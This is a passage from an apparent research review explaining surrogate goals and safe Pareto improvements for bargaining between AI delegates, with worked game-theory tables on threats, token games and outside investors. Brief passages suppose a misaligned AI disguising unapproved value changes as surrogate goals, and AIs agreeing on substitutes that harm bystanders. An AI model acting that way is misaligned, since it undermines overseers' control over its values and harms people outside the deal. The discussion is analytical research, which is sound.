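In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, Baumann (2019) adds that a threatener may care about more than the average result. In the model, the threatener knows how vulnerable the real goal is but has to estimate the vulnerability of the surrogate. If it particularly fears picking a target that turns out to hardly care, it will threaten the surrogate only if the surrogate looks much more vulnerable than the real goal. In one version of the model, the surrogate has to look about 1.6 times as vulnerable if the threatener's estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.7, and more than seven times as vulnerable if they are typically off by a factor of 7.4. These figures depend on the threatener's attitude to risk, and one that liked taking risks might prefer the surrogate because its vulnerability is uncertain. Baumann doesn't know whether real threateners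 would be this cautious.

It is hard to convince others that a surrogate goal is real. An agent that already has the goal would prefer to hide it, because revealing it invites threats, so it is easier to announce the goal before adopting it. Observers also tend to infer what agents care about from what they do, for example that an agent wants to survive because it often avoids danger. A surrogate goal that never interferes with anything gives them no such evidence. The agent could prove that the goal is real by putting a few resources into pursuing it, but this would leave its principal somewhat worse off.

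People also judge individuals by what is normal for their group. Someone who starts a fight assumes that a punch in the face will hurt, without studying the particular opponent. Someone who claimed to fear a tap on the chest would be believed only if most people shared that fear. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* suggests this may be one reason surrogate goals are so rare among people.

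AI systems may have an advantage here because a developer could give the same goal to every copy of a model, and a threatener might be able to inspect or simulate the agent instead of guessing. DiGiovanni suggests that verifying the goal itself might be enough, without checking how the agent would have behaved in other circumstances, but treats this as an open question. It is also unclear whether anyone could verify a goal inside a language model with the confidence these arguments require.

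### When the threatener's costs are private

Bob may not know exactly how difficult or damaging each threat would be for Alice to carry out. A friend at the warehouse might make sabotage easy for her, or her reputation might suffer if people saw her burning money. If Bob misjudges these factors, his real goal may still be the more attractive target.

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this case. Bob's benefit is *p* × *T* × *q*, where *p* is the chance that Alice carries out a threat, *T* is the harm it would do him and *q* is the chance that she finds the surrogate threat cheaper. His loss is half of Alice's average saving from the cheaper option, times the threat's credibility, a number between 0 and 1. The half comes from the Nash bargaining solution, under which Alice gains 50 cents more in concessions for each dollar she saves on carrying out a fully credible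 threat.

In the warehouse example, suppose the sabotage costs Alice 11 on average, the two costs vary independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 1 each, and only Alice knows the true figures. The table assumes the largest loss of bargaining power that the model allows.

| Average cost of surrogate threat | Chance that Alice switches | Bob's expected loss from sabotage | Bob's extra concessions |
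|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate goal | – | 40 | 0 |
| 11 | 50% | 20 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 76% | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 92% | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 99.8% | 0.1 | 2.0 |

If the surrogate threat costs Alice 10 to carry out, Bob now expects to lose 9.6 from sabotage instead of nothing. He can reduce this loss by lowering Alice's cost, but he then concedes more. He does best when her cost is between 7 and 8. Baumann concludes that Bob can't make the bargaining loss arbitrarily small while keeping a high chance of deflecting the threat.

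Bob loses little bargaining power here because the harm he would suffer from the sabotage is much larger than the uncertainty about Alice's costs. This should also be true of the extreme threats that motivate the research. For minor threats, or threateners whose costs are very hard to guess, a surrogate goal might not be worth the lost bargaining power.

### Keeping the goal in successors

Yudkowsky objected that an advanced AI would leave the surrogate goal out of its successors, since nobody would threaten to burn money if the successors didn't mind. Baumann adds that the AI might instead protect the first surrogate goal with a second one.

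Yudkowsky considers a partial fix in which the designers choose an event that nobody minds but that would probably happen at least once anyway. Removing the goal would then not prevent the event, so the agent would want its successor to keep watching for it. The designers would have to set the goal's strength so that the agent made only a small effort to prevent the event and didn't neglect everything else.

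This conflicts with Baumann's advice to choose something that almost never happens. But the small effort could also show observers that the goal is real, so some interference may be worth accepting to make the goal more durable and credible.

Baumann proposes making the agent value keeping its goals as they are. He acknowledges that nobody knows quite how to do this, and that making change impossible would be unwise if the agent later found a good reason to change its goals. He thinks an updateless agent would avoid the problem because it would have no added goal to delete. It would keep its original goal and take surrogate threats seriously because doing so is the best policy for achieving that goal.

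Rules meant to keep AI systems safe could also prevent them from adopting surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines an AI whose developers forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war had wiped out humanity, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult people. The exception would have to be narrow, since an AI with bad intentions might describe other changes to its values as surrogate goals.

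### Several threateners and several targets

A surrogate goal that is neutral for one threatener may not be neutral for another. Suppose sabotaging the warehouse would cost Alice 11 but Carol only 5. A surrogate threat that costs 10 wouldn't attract Carol, and one that costs 4.5 would be cheaper for Alice than necessary. The agent could apply the same cost ratio to each threatener separately, but it would have to know what sabotage would cost each of them.

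Most of Baumann's discussion of larger groups concerns cases with several targets. Suppose Bob's relatives also want him to stay alive, and each of them adopts a different surrogate goal. A death threat puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat against Bob's surrogate goal affects only him, so a blackmailer may prefer the death threat. If they all shared one surrogate goal, a threat meant for one person could end up harming people who had little to do with the dispute.

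Baumann's solution is a mapping from original goals to surrogate goals that preserves the "distance" between goals. Agents with the same original goal would get the same surrogate, and agents whose goals partly overlap would get surrogates that overlap to the same degree. He doesn't know how agents would agree on such a mapping. Some would also have reason to depart from it, because a rare surrogate goal might attract fewer threats, or a common one might come with powerful allies who could suppress threats against it.

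Oesterheld and colleagues note that a default threat by one agent against another might involve a third agent, while a simple surrogate threat leaves the third unaffected. If Carol rented space in Bob's warehouse, for instance, she might press him to pay Alice, but she would have no reason to if Alice threatened only to burn her own money. Such cases have no general solution yet.

### Comparison with refusing every threat

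Oesterheld and colleagues stress that a surrogate goal, unlike a commitment never to give in, doesn't harm the threatener. Alice therefore has no reason to resist the surrogate goal or to punish Bob for it. Bob also doesn't need to know how strong her position is. If he offered her a fixed payment to leave him alone, he would have to estimate what she could otherwise extract. With a surrogate goal, his agent responds as it would have anyway.

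Always refusing threats can also spare Bob the concessions. In the warehouse example, he expects to lose 18 per threat with the surrogate goal. If he always refuses, he loses nothing when this stops Alice from threatening him and 100 when it doesn't. Refusal is therefore better for him only if it prevents more than 82% of her threats. If the threatened harm were 10,000 instead of 100 and nothing else changed, refusal would have to prevent more than 99.8%.

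The two measures also fail differently when Alice doesn't believe in them. If she doubts the surrogate goal, Bob's expected loss goes back to 58, but if she doubts his policy of refusing and threatens him anyway, he loses 100.

Bob can both adopt a surrogate goal and refuse to be coerced, and Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first. Alice may want to punish him for refusing, and if the surrogate goal is already in place, she might do so by burning her own money.

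## Safe Pareto improvements and what they guarantee

Parties who disagree about how a dispute would end may be unable to agree on a deal, as when each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve. Stronger commitments alone don't solve this. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that many theorems show players who can bind themselves can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. But the players still have to choose one of those outcomes, and they can't tell whether it is an improvement unless they agree on what would have happened otherwise.

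A surrogate goal mostly avoids this difficulty, because it makes threats less harmful when they are carried out, whatever Alice and Bob's agent would otherwise have done. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are the broader class of arrangements with this property.

### The definition

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider principals who delegate a game to representatives. Call the original game Γ and the outcome the delegates would reach Π(Γ). The principals don't know this outcome and may not even be able to assign probabilities to it. A new game Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if, for every principal,

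u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where u is the principal's own payoff, which may differ from what the delegates are trying to maximise. The SPI is strict if there is also some chance that at least one principal ends up better off.

The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a broader definition that doesn't require delegates. Let p be the strategies that all the parties would have used, and P the set of strategies they might have used. An SPI is a change f such that, for every p in P, each party does at least as well under f(p) as under p.

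The improvement is safe because the guarantee holds for every p. An ordinary deal may be better on average if the parties' beliefs are right, but an SPI is at least as good however the original dispute would have gone. It isn't necessarily fair, because a party that would have got nearly everything may still get nearly everything after the change.

### The Demand Game

The dispute over the desert between Aliceland and Bobbesia becomes more interesting if the countries also have unarmed options. Each can invade, refrain but build defences, send only its leader to claim the desert, or do nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

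| | Bobbesia invades | Bobbesia defends | Bobbesia sends leader | Bobbesia does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland invades** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland defends** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland sends leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland does nothing** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country overruns an unarmed one, so a country does better with an army whatever its rival does. The delegates will therefore choose between invading and defending, and they may end up at war.

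The countries can prevent this by changing their delegates' instructions. Each tells its delegate to choose only between sending the leader and doing nothing, and to treat a meeting of the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The delegates then play this game:

| | Bobbesia sends leader | Bobbesia does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland sends leader** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland does nothing** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

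These are the same payoffs as in the armed part of the original game, so the delegates should send a leader exactly when they would have invaded. But if both leaders turn up, the countries themselves get 1 each, instead of −3 each from a war. In effect, both delegates have a surrogate goal.

The gain depends on what the delegates would have done:

| What the delegates would have done | Original game | New instructions | Agreement that both defend |
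|---|---|---|---|
| Both invade | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Each invades with probability 1/4 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland invades | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Only Bobbesia invades | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The second row is the equilibrium in which both delegates choose at random, and its payoffs are averages. The new instructions are never worse for either country. The simpler agreement for both to defend does just as well in the first two rows, but it leaves Aliceland worse off by 1 in the third and Bobbesia worse off by 1 in the fourth. A country that expects to win the standoff would refuse that agreement but would have no such reason to refuse the new instructions.

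Requiring safety can rule out good deals. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, suppose the delegates are equally likely to reach payoffs of 4 and 0 or of 0 and 4, so each principal expects 2. A deal that gave each principal 3 would be better on average, but it isn't safe, because the principal who would have got 4 gets less. Neither original outcome can be improved for one principal without hurting the other, so an SPI has to leave both as they are.

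### Making the instructions conditional

If Aliceland disarmed its delegate unconditionally, Bobbesia could invade and get 5 while Aliceland got −5. So each country's instruction must apply only if the other gives a matching one. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a program that plays the new game if the other side's program is identical and otherwise invades.

They prove that instructions of this general kind can support any SPI as an equilibrium, provided each party would have expected at least as much from the original game as it could secure against a hostile opponent. In the Demand Game, a country can secure 0 by building defences. When the condition holds, neither country can gain by withdrawing from the arrangement on its own.

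But the suggested program is itself a threat. If the two programs differed because of a clerical error, both might invade. A safer fallback would be to play the original game as usual. Bobbesia could then commit to invading and hope that Aliceland's delegate gave way, but it could have done that without the SPI too.

Sometimes only one party can bind its delegate. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two robots that share a resource and must choose which of two projects to work on. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal the resource, so Robot 2 wastes effort guarding it. If Robot 1's owner makes it unable to steal, Robot 2 no longer needs to guard the resource, and both owners gain. But this could change which project the robots choose, and the owners prefer different projects. So Robot 1's owner also adjusts the robot's goals to give the choice between projects the same structure as before.

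An owner who can commit alone may still have reason to choose a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) over committing to its favourite project. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the other side may retaliate against a commitment that leaves it worse off, as people do when they reject low offers in the ultimatum game. An SPI gives the other side no such reason to retaliate, because it leaves neither side worse off.

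### Delegates never choose dominated actions

The guarantee in the Demand Game depends on two assumptions about the delegates. One is about strictly dominated actions, which do worse than some other action whatever the other players do. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose these actions and that removing them from the game wouldn't change what the delegates do. The countries can therefore ignore the unarmed options when predicting how the original game would go.

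Game theorists rarely question this assumption for a game that people play once, but it can fail if the players meet repeatedly or can make further commitments. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 2, mutual cooperation gives each 3, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. If both players are sure to defect, an agreement to cooperate is an SPI. But players often cooperate when the game is repeated, even though cooperation is dominated in a single round. If one player would sometimes have got 4 without the agreement, the agreement might leave that player worse off.

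Similarly, if the two commissions could sign their own treaty, they might leave their armies at home without being told to. The treaty might give the desert to Aliceland, whereas the commissions might let Bobbesia have it under the new instructions. The countries could then no longer be sure that the new instructions were an improvement.

This limitation matters because the AI systems that motivate the research are the ones most likely to make further commitments. Oesterheld and Conitzer exclude the problem by assuming that delegates play the game in the ordinary way. They also assume that delegates have no interests of their own, which may not be true of a misaligned AI.

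A stronger version of the assumption would yield more SPIs but would be easier to doubt. In experiments on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also ruled out actions that do worse than a random mixture of other actions. This raised the proportion of games with an SPI by 11% to 53%, depending on the type of SPI.

### Delegates play games with the same structure in the same way

The other assumption is that delegates play isomorphic games isomorphically. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns the first into the second. Rescaling means multiplying the payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. Each player's payoffs can be rescaled separately, so nobody has to compare one party's gains with another's. The assumption applies only after all dominated actions have been removed.

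In rock–paper–scissors, renaming rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock produces the same game. If delegates had to respect every such renaming, a delegate that chose rock would also have to choose paper in the same game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) therefore assumes only that the delegates' choices match under at least one renaming. The principals don't need to know which one, because if one renaming leaves everyone at least as well off, every such renaming does.

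A more serious problem is that names and context can affect what players choose. Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whatever stands out, even if it makes no difference to the payoffs. A commission might hesitate to send an army but readily send a politician, even though it has been instructed to consider a clash between leaders as bad as a war. Suppose that in the original game Aliceland would have invaded and Bobbesia would have defended, for payoffs of 2 and 0. If Bobbesia's commission becomes bolder when no soldiers are involved, both leaders turn up and each country gets 1, which leaves Aliceland worse off by 1 than it would have been without the supposedly safe agreement.

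Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any context that matters should be part of the description of the game. The assumption then applies only if the context carries over along with the actions. This keeps the theory consistent, but designers still have to find out which details affect their delegates. For an AI trained on human writing, these details might include even the word "war".

Delegates that satisfy both assumptions are at least possible. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each delegate has a book with one page for every game structure, and that each page recommends an action. The delegate removes the dominated actions, finds the page with the matching structure and translates the recommendation back into an action in the original game. The countries only need to know that the delegates will use the same page for both games, not what the page recommends.

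The assumptions can also be too weak to justify an SPI that seems obvious. Suppose Aliceland can invade from the north or the south, and the two invasions have the same payoffs against an armed Bobbesia but slightly different payoffs against an unarmed one. Aliceland then has three actions left after dominated ones are removed, but only two unarmed actions to match them with. The two assumptions no longer establish that the new instructions are safe, although the dispute has hardly changed. To show that they are safe, the countries would also have to assume that delegates treat duplicate actions as one.

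### How hard it is to find an SPI

Some games have no SPI that works by changing the delegates' instructions. The countries in the Demand Game could replace the war only because they had unarmed options that their delegates would never have used. Ordinary Chicken has no such options, so the drivers would need another way to replace the crash. One possibility is a token game, in which the parties agree in advance how to translate symbolic moves into real ones.

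Using spare actions requires finding a counterpart for each surviving action, so that every combination of counterparts is at least as good for everyone as the combination it replaces. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete, even with two players. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can find one whenever one exists in time polynomial in the size of the game.

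The difficulty depends mainly on how many actions survive. If the players have *m* actions in total and *l* of them survive, Oesterheld and Conitzer's method takes at most roughly *m* to the power *l* steps. In the Demand Game this limit is 8⁴, or 4,096, which is trivial for a computer. If each player had 20 actions and half of them survived, the limit would be 40²⁰, or about 10³². These are worst-case figures, and a clever search might need far fewer steps in a particular game.

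For AI systems, the hardness result is a reason to start looking for SPIs early, but it doesn't make them impractical. One system could spend a long time searching, and the others could check its proposal without repeating the search. Writing down the game may be harder than the search. The result assumes a complete table of payoffs, which real disputes lack, and Oesterheld and Conitzer suspect that the problem is even harder when the game is described more compactly.

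### Inferring that one game is better than another

In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) separate judging a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) from finding one. They imagine someone choosing which of several games other people will play. This person doesn't know how any game would go but has some beliefs about how the games' outcomes are related, such as "if they would both dare in this game, they would both dare in that one".

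The paper treats each belief as a constraint on a pair of games and calls the network of these constraints a binary constraint structure. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good in every case that satisfies all the constraints. A single counterexample refutes a claimed improvement, so confirming one means ruling out every possible counterexample. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game is a safe improvement is co-NP-complete if the constraints can be of any kind, which means that no fast method works every time unless P = NP.

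The task becomes easy with more natural constraints, such as the two standard assumptions, which have a mathematical property called max-closedness. When the assumptions have this property and the list of games is finite, a computer can find every safe improvement in polynomial time by repeatedly applying a few simple rules. One rule chains constraints together. For example, the original Demand Game corresponds to its armed part, and the armed part corresponds to the unarmed game that the delegates play under their new instructions, so the original game corresponds to the unarmed game.

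The earlier hardness result therefore comes from the enormous number of new games the principals could give their delegates, since judging any one of them is comparatively easy. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that when the rules are complete for every finite part of an infinite collection of games, they are complete for the whole. More elaborate reasoning from the two standard assumptions wouldn't reveal any SPIs that the simple rules miss.

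The framework also allows other assumptions, including some that compare games with different structures. Suppose two hunters can each hunt stag or hare, and someone can choose which of these games they play:

| | Both hunt stag | Only the first hunts stag | Only the second hunts stag | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 8, 8 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 7, 7 |
| **Game 2** | 9, 8 | 1, 3 | 4, 1 | 7, 7 |

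Hunting stag is more attractive to both hunters in Game 2, so we can reasonably assume that anyone who would hunt stag in Game 1 would also do so in Game 2. If the hunters also always hunt the same animal, Game 2 is an SPI. Hunters who would have got 8 each in Game 1 get 9 and 8 in Game 2, and those who would have got 7 each still get at least 7. But if they might fail to coordinate, Game 2 could lead one of them to hunt stag alone, and both would do worse than if they had both hunted hare.

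Oesterheld and Conitzer question the assumption that players always reach an equilibrium when there are several. If the delegates in the Demand Game always settled on an equilibrium without randomising, war would never occur and the SPI would have nothing to improve.

### The justification gap

Even if an SPI is certain to improve on the default, some other strategy might be better still. Caspar Oesterheld has pointed out this gap in the case for his own proposal, and the Center on Long-Term Risk restates it using its own general definition. In the Demand Game, the default is to let the delegates play as they think best. The new instructions improve on this whatever the delegates would have done, but Aliceland could instead, for instance, publicly bind its delegate to invade. If Bobbesia's delegate gave way, Aliceland would get 2. Under the new instructions, it would average only 1 if both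 delegates chose at random.

Similarly, Bob's surrogate goal improves on his agent's usual policy of giving in to 60% of threats, but he might do even better by refusing them all.

Oesterheld discusses an answer he calls decision factorization, in which a party adopts the SPI first and only then decides about other commitments. Aliceland would first decide whether to accept the unarmed arrangement and later decide whether to bind its delegate to claim the desert. If it would make the same later decision whether or not it accepted, accepting can't hurt it. A binding claim earns Aliceland 2 if Bobbesia gives way, with or without the arrangement. If Bobbesia doesn't give way, Aliceland gets 1 with the arrangement and −3 without it.

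The weak point is the condition that the later decision stays the same. Once the arrangement is in place, a clash is much less bad for Aliceland's parliament, so it has more reason to bind its delegate to an aggressive claim. The delegate has no such reason because it still counts a clash as −3, so it should be the one to make any later commitments. This may be hard to arrange over a long period. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who expects to hand their resources to an AI in 20 years. It would be a problem if knowing they would use surrogate goals changed many of their decisions in the meantime.

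The other reply is to include every strategy among the originals, so that the comparison leaves out no alternative. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines an SPI as a change to any programs the players might use, not only programs that delegate the original game. The changed programs behave as the originals would unless that would lead to an inefficient outcome, in which case they switch to an outcome that is better for both players.

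Under this approach, Aliceland's binding order to invade would also have an SPI version. The delegate would insist on the desert just as firmly, but if Bobbesia's delegate did the same and both had agreed to the change, they would send leaders instead of armies. The SPI version of one strategy may still do worse than a different strategy. But that different strategy has an SPI version too, which does at least as well as the strategy it replaces when both sides make the change.

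This closes the gap as Oesterheld described it, but it doesn't prove that each party will want to take part. The comparison holds the parties' original strategies fixed, and a party might choose a more aggressive strategy if it knew a clash would be less damaging. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats whether parties will want to take part as a separate question. An SPI may leave everyone better off once their strategies are settled, but a party may still prefer not to offer it beforehand.

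### Who the guarantee leaves out

The definition covers only the parties whose payoffs appear in it. A few people live in the desert between Aliceland and Bobbesia, but the table doesn't include their payoffs. They happen to benefit when leaders replace armies, because nobody fights a war around their homes. Suppose the countries instead agreed to settle any clash by dividing the desert and expelling everyone who lived there. If this was also worth 1 to each country, it would be just as good an SPI.

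In the same way, two AIs might agree to stop destroying each other's computers and instead do something less harmful to themselves that hurts animals or digital minds. If neither AI cared about the victims, the change could leave both better off in every case and still cause suffering that the original conflict wouldn't have.

Victims get some protection if one of the parties cares about them, because harming them then lowers that party's payoff. But the payoff also includes everything else the party cares about, so other gains can outweigh the harm. Suppose a substitute outcome would make the mistreatment of some animals slightly worse, which Bob counts as a loss of $100, but would also save him $500. He would consider it an improvement even though the animals would be worse off. An SPI reliably protects victims only if the substitute outcome spares them, as it does when a threatener burns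 its own money instead.

Outsiders can also take part in an arrangement without being covered by its guarantee. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a scheme in which the players sell an investor a security that pays out if their contest ends badly. The players are certain to gain from the sale, but the investor takes an ordinary risk of losing money.

In the 2025 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer, the person choosing the game can rank the outcomes by any standard, including one that counts outsiders' interests. A regulator could require that a new arrangement be at least as good as the old one in every case, for the desert's residents as well as the two countries. Fewer arrangements would pass this stricter test, and the regulator would need the power to decide which games the countries may play.

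## Agreements that replace fighting with a substitute contest

Some proposals leave the parties' goals unchanged and have them agree beforehand to settle any clash by a contest that does less harm than fighting, such as a random draw. A court or other outsider can check afterwards whether they held the draw and whether the loser paid. Surrogate goals are harder to verify, because they work only if others believe that an agent really wants what its designers say it wants, and a court has no good way to check that.

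### Lotteries and simulated wars

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) treats war as a destructive lottery. Suppose A and B both want a territory worth 100 that they can't divide. A would win a war 70% of the time, and the war would destroy 20% of the territory's value. Fighting is worth 56 to A and 24 to B. If they drew lots with the same odds, the draw would be worth 70 to A and 30 to B. Powell shows that whenever two sides agree about how a war would go, both prefer a lottery that has the same odds and destroys nothing. So indivisible stakes alone don't explain war. Fearon mentions that Mafia dons apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

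But the two sides have to agree on the odds. In Fearon's example, two states are bargaining over $100, and a war would cost each $20. If both know the odds are even, war is worth $30 to each and an even draw is worth $50. But if each is sure it would win, each values war at $80 and turns the draw down.

A simulated war avoids this problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes agents that bargain as they originally would have but, if bargaining fails, honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Two states that are each sure of winning would expect $100 from the simulation but only $80 from a real war, which costs each side $20, so both would accept. The state that is mistaken would lose the simulation, but it would also have lost the real war and paid the $20.

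Each side has to trust that the simulation would match reality. Gartzke points out in *Blood and Robots* that adversaries who haven't fought can't be sure what using force would lead to, and are tempted to exaggerate their strength and resolve. The simulation would need information about each side's secret weapons and how much damage each would endure before giving up. AI systems might be able to submit the programs they would fight with, but each would want proof that the other hadn't submitted a fiercer version of itself.

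Both sides also have to bind themselves to the result before they see it. Otherwise, a side that lost the simulated war to a weapon it had never heard of could find a defence against it and then start the real war. If digital minds can suffer, a simulation detailed enough to include soldiers and civilians might cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

The Center on Long-Term Risk names single combat and counting coup as historical precedents, though with important differences. In single combat, champions fight in place of armies. WeHo Online's *Has an Important Battle Ever Been Decided by Single Combat?* finds many stories of this but few documented cases, and those concern minor disputes. One difficulty is that a duel tests the champions and not the armies, so a state with the stronger army may prefer war. In Fearon's example, a state with an 80% chance of winning the war would expect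 $60 from fighting and only $50 from an even duel.

Another difficulty is that the two sides may disagree about who won. *Combat of Champions* (Cooper and Cooper) retells Herodotus's story of 300 Spartans who fought 300 Argives over the town of Thyraea in 546 BC. By nightfall only two Argives and one Spartan were left. The Argives ran home to announce their victory, while the Spartan stayed on the field and stripped the dead, as was customary. Both sides claimed to have won, and their armies fought after all.

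Counting coup was a custom among the Plains Indians of North America in which a warrior won prestige by touching an enemy and getting away unharmed. It let warriors prove themselves without killing. But they did it during real fighting, and their enemies hadn't agreed to give anything up if they were touched.

### Token games

Making a clash less harmful can change how people act before it. Suppose the drivers in Chicken agree that if both dare, they will toss a coin for who swerves. Each then averages 3 from a clash instead of −9. Daring is now better than swerving whatever the other driver does, so both dare. A driver who would have won the original standoff and received 5 now averages 3. This is why the agents in a simulated war have to bargain as they would have without the agreement, and it is hard for anyone else to verify that they do.

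A token game doesn't rely on such a promise, because a clash still lowers the players' payoffs enough to keep their incentives the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which Player 2 can also concede. Conceding gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0, whatever Player 1 does. Player 2 would never concede in the ordinary game, because swerving is always better for it than conceding.

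Instead of driving, each player secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. These moves mean nothing in themselves, but the players have committed to act on them as follows:

| What the players write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How they produce the new payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve |
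| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 4 |

Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. Nobody does worse in any row, and a player who would have won the standoff still gets 5. The strategic structure is unchanged. In both games, a player is indifferent between daring and swerving when the other dares one time in six. If both players randomise at that rate, each averages about 3.83 in the token game, compared with 2.67 in the original. If we assume that people play games with the same structure in the same way, the token game is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI).

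However, the players still sometimes crash. This doesn't change their average payoffs, but it can harm pedestrians. If the players could each destroy 5 units of their own wealth, they could produce the same −2 while both swerving. Anyone designing a token game to protect bystanders should therefore consider how it produces bad outcomes, as well as how bad those outcomes are for the players.

Some token games don't need payments. In an example from *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, two countries dispute a sea route that melting ice has opened. Each can claim either the whole route or only the disputed part, and can either send its navy or just announce its claim. Claiming the whole route is dominated, which leaves a game of Chicken over the disputed part. If both countries send their navies, each gets −10. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 2.

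The token game turns every payoff v into an average payoff of 0.6v + 2, using options that the countries would otherwise avoid. Suppose only the first country writes "navy". Both then claim the whole route, and a draw decides which one sends its navy, with a two-thirds chance that it is the first country. The country that sends its navy gets 8 and the other gets −1, so the first country averages 5, the same as in the original game, and the second averages 2 instead of 0. But the first country, which would have been certain of 5, now has a one-in-three chance of getting −1.

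The paper's table gives −5.5 for a clash, but its stated formula gives −4. The countries could produce −4 by going to war half the time and otherwise both announcing their claims to the disputed part. The difference matters because a harsher clash changes the incentives. In the original game, the countries are indifferent when each sends its navy about 23% of the time. That rate stays the same with −4 but falls to about 19% with −5.5.

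### Burning value, side payments and outside investors

A token game has to rescale all of a player's payoffs by one formula. It can't change the payoffs of an outcome that is already efficient, because one player could gain only at the other's expense. In ordinary Chicken, where nobody can concede, the outcome where a player gets 5 and the one where it gets 1 are both efficient. The formula therefore has to leave 5 and 1 unchanged, and the only formula that does this also leaves every other payoff unchanged, including the −9 for a crash.

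Sauerberg and Oesterheld study three additions that get round some of these limits. The first is a commitment to burn, or destroy, value. In one of their games, an outcome gives Player 1 a payoff of 4 and Player 2 nothing. The token game has to raise Player 1's payoff to 5 and keep Player 2's at zero, but any outcome that gives Player 1 more than 4 also gives Player 2 more than zero. With the commitment, the players can choose an outcome worth 5 to each, after which Player 2 burns its 5. Player 1 gains and Player 2 is no worse off than it would have been.

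With two players, burning makes an SPI possible whenever none of the outcomes they might reach is efficient. If exactly one pair of payoffs is efficient, an SPI exists only if that pair gives one player its highest payoff and that player could also have received a different payoff. If several pairs are efficient, no SPI exists. In two-player games where an ordinary token game can't produce an SPI, adding burning can benefit only one of the players.

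The second addition is side payments, which allow any set of payoffs whose total the players could produce. Suppose Player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for winning ordinary Chicken. That outcome now has the highest total, 7, so only its payoffs are fixed. If Player 2 wins the token contest, the players can let Player 1 win the real one and pay 4 to Player 2. Player 2 still gets 5, and Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1. Player 1's payoff from a clash also rises, from −9 to −6. Player 2's payoffs never change, so only Player 1 gains.

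Side payments always make an SPI possible when none of the outcomes the players might reach has the highest possible total payoff. If some of these outcomes do, an SPI exists only if at least one player gets the same payoff in all of the highest-total outcomes, that payoff is the player's highest or lowest, and the player could also have got a different payoff. Ordinary Chicken fails this test because every outcome except the crash has the highest total, 6, and each player's payoff varies among those outcomes.

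The third addition works even there. The players create a security that pays its holder 24 if both write "dare" and nothing otherwise, and they sell it to an outside investor. The payout of 24 is the difference between the best total, 6, and the total from a crash, −18. If both write "dare", they both swerve instead of crashing and get 3 each. Each then pays the investor 12, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. They keep what the investor paid for the security whatever happens.

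If each player dares one time in six, the security is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. An investor who pays that much raises the players' expected total from about 5.33 to 6, the highest total possible in Chicken. A more cautious investor might pay only 0.1, but each player would still gain 0.05. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the investor considers possible exactly the outcomes the players might reach, and will pay something for any security with a positive expected value. They prove that the scheme then fails only if those outcomes all have the same total and no other outcome has a higher one.

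The investor would like the players to clash, so the scheme has to prevent the investor from influencing them. The players could also raise the security's price by committing to aggressive strategies, so they must not do this until they have sold it. Each player might also infer from a high price that the other is likely to dare. A third party can prevent this by holding the money in escrow and keeping the price secret until the contest is over.

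If nobody is willing to bet, two separate pairs of players could swap securities. Each pair would pay the other when its own members clashed, and neither pair would need to estimate probabilities.

All these schemes assume that players can pay whatever they owe, which is a strong assumption for the conflicts that worry researchers most. If two AI systems would each lose nearly everything in a war, the matching payment would be just as large, and the loser would have a powerful incentive not to pay it.

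### How often an improvement exists

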